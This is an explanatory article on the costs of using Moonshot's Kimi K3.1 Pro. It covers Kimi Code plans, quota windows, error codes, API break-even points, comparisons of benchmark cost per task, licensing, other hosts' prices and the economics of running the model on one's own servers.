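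Members sign in to these programs with their Kimi account. They can also create up to five API keys to use their membership quota in other companies' coding tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Moonshot requires each tool to keep its real User-Agent, the label that identifies a program to a server, and may suspend the benefits of members who alter it.

### Keys, addresses and model names

Kimi Code and the pay-as-you-go API both run K3.1 Pro and accept the same three request formats, but almost everything else in their setup differs.

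| | Kimi Code | Pay-as-you-go API |
|---|---|---|
| Where to create a key | Kimi Code Console | API platform's console |
| Server address | Contains "kimi" and "coding" | Contains "moonshot" |
| Standard version | k3.1-pro | kimi-k3.1-pro |
| Faster version | k3.1-pro-highspeed | kimi-k3.1-pro-highspeed |
| Payment | Membership quota | By the token |

A key from the wrong system produces error 401, but a wrong model name can be harder to notice. According to Kimi's *Model Configuration*, requests with a mistyped name fall back to K2.8 Preview, a lighter model, with reasoning turned off, whereas Kimi's *Error Reference* lists an error 400 for unknown names. A programmer who copies kimi-k3.1-pro from the API documentation into Kimi Code might therefore get an error or, without realising it, answers from a weaker model.

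To get the full context window in Claude Code, members enter k3.1-pro[1m] in its environment variables. Entering this in other tools can cause an error.

Moonshot's documentation is also inconsistent about K3.1 Pro's default reasoning level in Kimi Code, which is listed as high in the configuration guide and max in the product overview, so it is best to set the level explicitly. As on the API, members can't turn reasoning off.

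### What each plan includes

Any plan from Plus upwards includes K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code, but the full context window and Highspeed start at Pro.

| | New plans | Older plans |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with up to 256K tokens of context | Plus and above | Moderato and above |
| K3.1 Pro with up to 1M tokens of context | Pro and above | Allegretto and above |
| K3.1 Pro Highspeed | Pro and above | Allegretto and above |

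China's old Andante plan includes Kimi Code but not K3.1 Pro.

These rules are less restrictive than those for the Kimi assistant, where chats of up to a million tokens require Max. A Pro member with one very long document may be able to put it in a folder and open it with Kimi Code instead of upgrading.

The 256K limit (262,144 tokens) is enough for many coding jobs. The 30-call session described earlier ends with 216,000 tokens of input. If it continued in the same way, a Plus member would reach the limit on the 42nd call and get error 403. The member could then either upgrade or compact the conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary, which may lose details.

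Pro members may not be able to fill the larger window either. Kimi's error guide gives a total limit of 2 MB for the messages in a request, which is only about 520,000 to 700,000 tokens of English at three to four characters per token. The limit may date from older models, but the guide lists exceeding it as the most common error of its type.

### The quota cost of long context and Highspeed

Kimi Code offers K3 with either a 256K or a 1M context window, and the 1M version uses about twice as much quota. Moonshot recommends the 256K version for making a quota last longer, so the difference seems to depend on the version a member chooses, not on the length of the conversation.

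K3.1 Pro has no separate 256K version, and Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a different quota rate for long context. It's also unclear which of K3's two rates is closer to the standard K3.1 Pro's. Long conversations use more quota in any case, because the conversation history is resent.

Highspeed uses about twice as much quota as the standard version. For long sessions, Highspeed is a worse deal here than on the API, where the 30-call session costs only 1.5 times as much because the price of cached input doesn't double.

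While generating, Highspeed also uses up a quota four to six times as fast as the standard version, because it does the same work in a half to a third of the time and uses twice the quota. An allowance that would last two hours of continuous output on the standard version would last 20 to 30 minutes on Highspeed.

### The five-hour window

The five-hour window limits how much quota a member can use in that time, not how many hours they can work. According to Kimi's *Membership Benefits*, the window applies to both new and older plans, and all of a member's devices and keys share it. If a member starts at 9:00 and uses up the quota by 11:00, they presumably have to wait until 14:00. The Kimi Code Console shows the exact reset time.

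Moonshot doesn't appear to publish the current size of the window in tokens. A March reply in *On $99 plan but ran out of quota in 3 days*, a thread on its developer forum, put the window at about 300 to 1,200 model calls. The reply predates K3 and K3.1 Pro, so that figure is a poor guide to the current models.

### The monthly total and the old weekly limit

Once a member's shared monthly credits run out, Kimi Code stops working even if the five-hour window still has room.

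In one user's measurement, the hour of normal use that took 1.07% of the month's credits also took 27% of the window, according to 李丹. At that rate, a full window would use about 4% of the month's credits, so the credits would last for about 25 full windows. Someone who used up one window every working day would use nearly all their credits.

Only the older plans have a weekly limit. It refreshes every seven days from the subscription date, and unused quota doesn't carry over. Another user told Huxiu that a long job took 14% of her weekly quota and 2.68% of her monthly quota, so the weekly quota is about 19% of the monthly one.

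If that ratio is typical, the weekly limit lets a member who uses only Kimi Code spend at most about 82% of their credits in a 30-day month. An Allegretto subscriber who moves to Pro may lose a fifth of their credits, but someone who uses only Kimi Code already can't spend about that share.

### The concurrency cap

Moonshot also limits how many requests an account can run at once. Kimi (2026) says higher plans have higher caps but gives no numbers. The forum reply in March gave a maximum of 30.

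Moonshot's error guide attributes this limit to risk control, the company's checks for abuse. Kimi's *Community Guidelines* say that heavy use alone doesn't normally trigger those checks. Members may use a VPN or several devices but may not share an account. Anyone who thinks Moonshot has restricted them by mistake can appeal by email.

### Errors and remaining quota

Several different problems produce error 429, so the text of the message is more useful than the number.

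| Problem | Error | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Five-hour window used up | 429 | Wait for the reset, upgrade or pay for Extra Usage |
| Weekly limit reached (older plans) | 429 | Wait for the reset, upgrade or pay for Extra Usage |
| Monthly credits used up | 429 | Wait for the next billing cycle, upgrade or pay for Extra Usage |
| Too many requests running at once | 429 | Let some finish, or appeal |
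| Moonshot's servers overloaded | 429 | Try again later |
| Model or context length not in the plan | 403 | Upgrade or change the model or context length |
| Wrong or expired key | 401 | Correct or replace the key |

Retrying a request won't fix a quota error, but it may work when the servers are overloaded. Moonshot says overloads can happen on weekdays from 14:00 to 17:00, presumably Beijing time, which is early morning in London.

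Members can check their remaining quota by typing /usage in the command-line tool or opening the Kimi Code Console. The monthly total is also in the Kimi app's settings, under My Quota. If usage looks too high, the Console's usage history may show requests the member didn't make, which can mean that someone else has their key.

### Extra Usage

If a member has switched on Extra Usage, the agent keeps working without an error after reaching a quota limit, and Moonshot charges the member's prepaid balance. This also happens when only the five-hour quota has run out, so a member can pay extra early in the month with most of their credits unused.

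The charges are close to the API prices. The international edition of Kimi's *Membership Benefits* sets a minimum top-up of $10 and a maximum balance of $2,000. The balance doesn't expire, but Moonshot generally doesn't refund it. Members can set a monthly spending cap, which is sensible before leaving an agent to work alone.

When the balance is nearly empty, Moonshot guarantees only that the current model call will finish, so the agent could stop halfway through a code change.

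### Complaints about K3.1 Pro

A Reddit user's 3D game demo used up the quota for a five-hour window in about ten minutes without producing a result. The user hadn't turned on sub-agents, according to Huxiu.

Moonshot doesn't appear to have replied to that user directly. In the general apology reprinted by 扬子晚报, it promised fewer sub-agent calls and shorter output. If the demo really ran without sub-agents, only the shorter output would have helped. Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026) also points to a shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies, which makes it hard for Moonshot to solve the problem by raising quotas.

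Other users, including one cited in Tech星球's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), reported very different rates of use:

| Job | Reported quota use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Installing one Skill, an add-on for the agent | 70% of a five-hour window | 李丹 |
| Reviewing a project's architecture, with five sub-agents | A whole window in under 20 minutes | Huxiu |
| Drawing a pelican riding a bicycle | 87% of a window in 1 hour 47 minutes | Tech星球 |
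| Making 100 gallery pieces with Agent Swarm | A whole window in about a minute, with no result | 李丹 |
| Building a desktop program in about six hours | 14% of a week's quota | Huxiu |

These reports are anecdotes. The users may have had different plans and settings, and people who use up a whole window in minutes are more likely to post than people who don't. Moonshot described the gallery job as a single user's case. Most of the reports date from before the company finished its changes.

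Still, they show how hard it is to predict from a job's description how much quota it will use. Installing one add-on used more than twice as much of a window as another user's hour of normal work. In the time the pelican took, the model could have generated about 490,000 tokens at the standard version's measured speed of 77 tokens per second, which would cost $4.90 on the API.

K3.1 Pro also seems to need more tokens than K3. A developer who ran the same task on both counted about 1.44 million tokens on K3.1 Pro and 610,000 on K3. If the mix of input and output tokens were the same, the task would cost 57% more on K3.1 Pro through the API, despite its lower prices.

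Members can reduce the risk by starting with low reasoning effort, avoiding sub-agents and checking /usage after the first few minutes. As on the API, keeping the same model and effort level throughout a session helps preserve the cache. K2.8 Preview may be enough for routine work. Moonshot describes it as close to K3 in performance, with more efficient reasoning.

Members may be unable to use Kimi even when they have quota left. After the apology, some paying members were still told that Kimi was busy and that they should try again later or upgrade, according to Tech星球.

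### Subscription or API

A membership is cheaper than the API if the work it covers would cost more than the plan's price at API rates. Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens its credits are worth, so the table gives only break-even points for the international plans, based on the 30-call coding session, which costs $1.79 on the API.

| Plan | Break-even API spending per month | With annual billing | Sessions needed with monthly billing | Break-even share of monthly credits per session |
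|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $19 | $15 | 11 | 9.4% |
| Pro | $39 | $31 | 22 | 4.6% |
| Max | $99 | $79 | 56 | 1.8% |
| Ultra | $199 | $159 | 112 | 0.9% |

Members can use the last column to test a plan. If a Pro member runs a session of this size and the balance falls by 2%, the month's credits would cover 50 such sessions, which would cost about $89 on the API. If the balance falls by 6%, the credits would cover only about 16 sessions, worth less than $30, and the API would be cheaper.

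The few available measurements suggest that a membership is usually cheaper for regular programming. The six-hour job used 2.68% of a month's credits, or about ¥5 of the fee on China's ¥199 plan. On the Chinese API, where output costs ¥68 per MTok, ¥5 would pay for about 16 minutes of output and no input. If the user had the ¥699 plan, the job's share of the fee would be about ¥19, which would pay for only an hour of output. The job almost certainly used more than ¥5 worth of tokens, and probably more than ¥19 worth including input.

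Moonshot also says that heavy users usually get better value from upgrading than from Extra Usage, which costs about as much as the API. The company has an interest in selling larger plans, but its advice fits these figures.

The API makes more sense for people who program only occasionally. If a window is 4% of the month's credits, someone who works four days a month and exhausts two windows each day uses only about a third of the credits they paid for. The API is also the better choice for custom tools and automated jobs, which might otherwise stop when a window runs out.

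A regular user who isn't sure can try Plus for a month with Extra Usage switched off and see how many credits each job uses. The larger plans offer about the same number of credits per dollar, so the result should be a fair guide to their value too. The trial won't show how quickly Highspeed or very long contexts use up credits, because Plus includes neither.

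## How the price compares with other models and other hosts

At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Willison noted. Franzen added that it cost half as much as Meta's Muse Wonder and about the same as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet.

Two other Chinese models from the same month were far cheaper. Huxiu added the price of one MTok of uncached input to the price of one MTok of output and got $12 for K3.1 Pro and $0.75 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 also cost $0.75 outside peak hours, and $1.50 during peak hours.

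OpenAI has since released two models. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

| Price per MTok | Input | Output | One MTok of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
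| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $24.00 |
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | $24.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $48.00 |

The GPT-6.2 prices date from mid-November and the other rivals' prices from October, so some may have changed.

In Huxiu's comparison, K3.1 Pro costs 16 times as much as the two Flash models. That ratio applies to equal amounts of input and output, but few jobs use as much output as input. K3.1 Pro costs 13.3 times as much for uncached input and 16.7 times as much for output. The earlier request, with 200,000 tokens of company reports and 8,000 tokens of output, costs $0.48 on K3.1 Pro and about $0.035 on either Flash model off-peak, a ratio of almost 14.

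GPT-6.2 Astra's uncached input costs four times as much as K3.1 Pro's, but its cached input costs only twice as much, at $0.40 per MTok. The 30-call coding session would cost three times as much on GPT-6.2 Astra (about $5.34, before any extra charge for cache writes) as on K3.1 Pro ($1.79). This assumes both models use the same number of tokens, which they probably wouldn't.

### Tokens and the cost of a task

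A model with a higher price per token can cost the same or less to use if it needs fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding-agent tasks, although its prices were 2.5 times as high, because it used a third of the tokens. It also scored two points higher.

Artificial Analysis calculates a cost per task from its Intelligence Index. For each set of tests, it adds up the charges for input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the results, weighting each set as the index does.

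In the launch test, Artificial Analysis ran K3.1 Pro on version 4.3.2 of the index, which had ten sets of tests. The model scored 55, the fourth-highest of 215 models. It cost $2.11 per task and generated 150 million output tokens, 72% above the median for comparable models. GPT-6 Astra generated 42 million on an older version of the index, about a third below the median of 62 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The two totals can't be compared directly because they come from different tests.

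K3.1 Pro also used enough extra tokens to cancel out Moonshot's price cut. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* puts K3's cost at $2.00 per task, apparently on the same version of the index. K3.1 Pro's tokens would have cost almost $3.17 per task at K3's prices. Customers who expected to save a third by moving from K3 may therefore save nothing on difficult jobs, though they get a better model.

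Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, with harder tests. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on this version. The standard version got the same score in Artificial Analysis' separate comparison with the Highspeed version, and cost $3.68 per task.

| Model | Input and output price per MTok | Score on version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 58 | $10.04 |
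| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 57 | About $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 46 | $3.68 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis' statement that it costs about 15% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra.

K3.1 Pro compares worst with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same input and output prices. K3.1 Pro cost 2.9 times as much per task and scored nine points lower. GPT-6.2 Sol has widened the gap. Artificial Analysis also reports in its November article that only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offer the best available score for their cost per task. A customer could therefore match or beat any K3.1 Pro result on the index for less money with another model.

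K3.1 Pro's price compares better with that of Claude Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much per token but 2.7 times as much per task. Opus users can also save money by lowering its reasoning effort, which reduced the cost to $0.98 per task and the score to 35.

These averages are for a particular mix of work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5 of the index. AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office tasks that produce files, counts for 15%, and so does a set of 3,000 short factual questions. A company that mainly asks short questions will pay much less per task than the table suggests, and one that runs long agent jobs may pay more.

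K3.1 Pro's results also vary a lot by type of work. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on coding and other command-line work, and this was the highest score of any model. On a similar test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 at automating business software, by 73% to 70%, but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, by 52% to 61%. K3.1 Pro may be a reasonable choice for a customer who wants an agent to repair software, despite its overall score, but it is probably the wrong choice for a laboratory.

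### The cost of a finished task

Cost per task counts failed attempts the same as successful ones. A customer usually wants to know what a correct result costs, which also depends on how often the model succeeds and how much it costs to check its work:

**Cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate**

The division works because a model that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts. At a 50% success rate, for example, it needs two attempts on average, and the customer pays for and checks both.

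The success rate can greatly affect the cost of a finished task. K3 solved 13% of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 67%. If each attempt cost the same as that model's average task on the whole index, a finished task would cost about $15.40 on K3 and $3.15 on K3.1 Pro, even though their attempts cost almost the same. The real figures would be different, because attempts on this test may cost more or less than the average.

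The cost of checking the output can also make K3.1 Pro cheaper to use than a Flash model. Suppose a company wants a list of the risks described in its 200,000 tokens of reports. As invented success rates, say K3.1 Pro gets the list right 80% of the time and the Flash model 50%. If a person paid $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each list, each check costs $2.

| | K3.1 Pro | Flash model |
|---|---|---|
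| One attempt | $0.48 | $0.035 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Finished task, with free automatic checking | $0.60 | $0.07 |
| Finished task, with a $2 check of each attempt | $3.10 | $4.07 |

The Flash model is much cheaper when checking is free, even though it fails half the time, but K3.1 Pro is cheaper when each check costs $2. At these success rates, the two models cost the same when a check costs about 71 cents, or 42 seconds of the person's time.

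The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is too optimistic if the model failed because the job was too hard for it. The Flash model might get the same half of the reports right every time and the other half wrong every time, so retrying would not help.

In that case, it can make sense to try the Flash model first and send only its failures to K3.1 Pro. If checking is free, the first attempt costs 3.5 cents and the half of the reports that need K3.1 Pro cost another 60 cents each, for an average of about 34 cents per finished task. With the $2 check, the average is about $3.59, so starting with K3.1 Pro would be cheaper.

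### Is K3.1 Pro worth more than a cheap model?

According to Huxiu, K3.1 Pro may be worth its price if it solves problems that the Flash models can't or saves people from redoing work, but the cheaper model is more attractive when both can do the job.

The test scores support paying more for K3.1 Pro on difficult work. It led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 55 to 45 on the older version of the Intelligence Index and by 46 to 32 on version 5. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of version 5, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data. The results were similar when K3 launched. It cost more to run on AA-Briefcase than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, but Artificial Analysis ranked its work second only to Claude Fable 5's.

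A model with a higher overall score can still do worse on a particular job. On FrontierCode 2.0, which rates code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, the highest of any open-weight model. Artificial Analysis counts K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in the same article, so it apparently scored lower despite costing many times as much per token.

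The cheap models are also improving in ways the price per token doesn't reflect. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek trained its October model to finish tasks sooner and with less output. MiniMax says M3.1 Flash cut the overall cost of agent tasks by 70% compared with its predecessor.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, as smart but expensive, and says that many tasks already can't justify its price. K3.1 Pro also has cheaper rivals, so routine work such as sorting emails or extracting dates from forms may not justify its price either.

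For most customers, the closest alternative is probably GPT-6.2 Sol rather than a Flash model. Sol has the same prices as K3.1 Pro, a higher overall score and a much lower cost per task. K3.1 Pro's main advantages are its strong results in command-line work and business automation, and its open weights, which OpenAI doesn't offer for Sol.

### The weights and the licence

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by its deadline of 4 November. TechNode reported the release the next day and said Huawei had already announced support for the model on its AI systems.

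Anyone can download the model's weights, but the licence may limit who can sell access to it. Moonshot's licences have become stricter. According to Willison (2026), K2's licence added only one condition to the permissive MIT licence, which was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently.

K3's licence also requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before they sell the model as a cloud service. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

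K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which its Hugging Face page lists as "kimi-k3.1-pro". Moonshot probably hasn't dropped K3's hosting condition after only three months, but the terms may differ. A company that wants to sell access to K3.1 Pro is safer reading the new licence than relying on summaries of the old one. K3's hosting condition doesn't apply to a company that runs the model only for its own staff.

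The condition lets Moonshot earn money when customers use another host, and hosts that share their revenue with Moonshot have less room to undercut its prices. According to Outlook Business, Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals over K3 with large American technology companies and has reportedly signed similar deals with smaller cloud platforms. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International confirmed in July that it had one.

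### Prices at other hosts

Moonshot was the only company selling K3.1 Pro on launch day, but others have since been able to sell it too. *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API*, a December guide from the American company Together AI, lists the same prices as Moonshot, $2.00 and $10.00 per MTok. Together AI also offers fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples.

Together AI's price for cached input is worth checking before a long agent job. Together AI matched all three of Moonshot's prices for K3, including $0.30 for cached input, so it may well charge $0.20 for cached input on K3.1 Pro. The 30-call coding session would cost $9.93 instead of $1.79 on a host that charged $2.00 for input and $10.00 for output but had no cache discount.

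Other hosts have offered K3 for longer, and their prices for it vary widely. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a ModelIndex page, listed 26 providers on 5 October. This table compares Moonshot's K3 prices with those of three hosts that had very low input prices, and shows what two of the earlier jobs would cost.

| Kimi K3, price per MTok | Input | Cached input | Output | 200,000 tokens of reports | 30-call coding session |
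|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $0.72 | $2.68 |
| Relace | $0.65 | $0.45 | $13.00 | $0.23 | $2.76 |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $0.22 | $14.00 | $0.25 | $1.77 |
| Wafer | $0.70 | $0.45 | $15.00 | $0.26 | $2.86 |

All three hosts cost about a third as much as Moonshot for the company reports, which contain no cached input. Relace and Wafer charge less than a quarter of Moonshot's price for uncached input but 50% more for cached input. The coding session is mostly cached input, so it costs slightly more on those two hosts than on Moonshot.

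InferenceNet is the cheapest host for the session, but at its measured speed of 7 tokens per second, it would take nearly two hours to generate the output, plus about half an hour in total waiting for the 30 replies to start. At its measured 150 tokens per second, Relace would generate the same output in five minutes, but it was available only 90.1% of the time. An agent that makes 30 calls in a row is more likely to hit an outage than a program that makes one.

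On 5 October, K3's lowest prices were $0.65 for input and $9.00 for output. By the 23rd, ModelIndex listed $0.24 and $5.50, though not necessarily from the same host. The later prices are about 8% and 37% of Moonshot's, so the K3 licence didn't prevent deep discounts. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters and should cost other companies about as much to run. Similar discounts on it are possible, but customers can't count on them until a host publishes a price.

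### Checking that a host runs the model properly

Two hosts running the same weights can give answers of different quality. A host might store the parameters less precisely to save memory (quantisation). It might also limit the context window, use the wrong sampling settings or damage the model's requests to use tools. The last problem is particularly serious for agents, because one badly formatted request can stop a job.

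Quantisation alone isn't a warning sign, because Moonshot also serves K3.1 Pro quantised, in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per parameter. Relace and InferenceNet list four-bit formats for K3 too, so they don't necessarily compress the model more than Moonshot does.

Moonshot AI's Kimi Vendor Verifier is a project for finding faulty hosts. The original version, made for K2, sends the same requests to Moonshot's API and to another host. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether its tool calls follow the required format.

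The first check produces an F1 score:

**F1 = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + host only + Moonshot only)**

Here "both" is the number of requests in which the model used a tool on both services, and the other two terms are the numbers of requests in which it did so on only one. Suppose it used a tool on both services in 450 requests, only on the host's in 50 and only on Moonshot's in 50. The F1 score would be 900 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9.

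Even a perfect host wouldn't score exactly 1, because the model's output is partly random and can differ between identical requests. A useful comparison therefore includes a second run on Moonshot's own API to show how much difference is normal. Moonshot has a commercial interest in customers distrusting other hosts, though the test is easy to repeat.

Artificial Analysis runs its own comparison of hosts, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. The November update added GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open, but the announcement doesn't mention K3.1 Pro. Until independent results are available, a customer can send a hundred of its own requests to both Moonshot and the cheaper host and compare the answers, tool requests and token counts. Token counts matter because a host with a lower price per token can still cost more if its version of the model reasons for longer.

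### Running the model yourself

A company can avoid paying by the token by running the model on its own servers, but it needs enough expensive memory to hold all the weights at once. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and K3.1 Pro's should be about the same size if Moonshot has kept the format. At a little over four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters need roughly 1.5 terabytes.

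Eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, with 288 GB of memory each, have about 2.3 terabytes. That leaves around 700 GB for users' conversations, the cache and the software. Eight of the older H200 processors have only 1.1 terabytes, so a company would need at least two eight-processor servers. TechNode names Huawei's Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 as alternatives. The Hugging Face page gives instructions for starting the model with vLLM, including a short command.

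SemiAnalysis assumes that each B300 costs $2.26 an hour, so eight would cost about $13,200 a month. That would buy about 7,400 of the coding sessions on Moonshot's API, or more than 330 every working day. A small customer might well pay more for the B300s.

Whether the servers are cheaper depends on how busy they are. SemiAnalysis put K3's running cost at $0.14 per million total tokens when each user gets 75 tokens per second, about the speed of the standard K3.1 Pro. At that rate, a session of 4.8 million tokens would cost $0.67 in processor time, compared with $1.79 on the API. But the company pays for the processors at night and at weekends too, so it would have to use about 38% of their capacity, averaged over the month, to match the API's price. This calculation leaves out the cost of maintenance engineers and any spare machines, and it assumes K3.1 Pro runs as efficiently as K3.

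A team that works eight hours a day, five days a week, uses its servers for about 24% of the month, so it couldn't reach 38% without running jobs overnight. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run K3 themselves because of the computing costs, and the same is probably true of K3.1 Pro. The exceptions are likely to be companies with a steady, very large workload and those that can't send their data to an outside provider.
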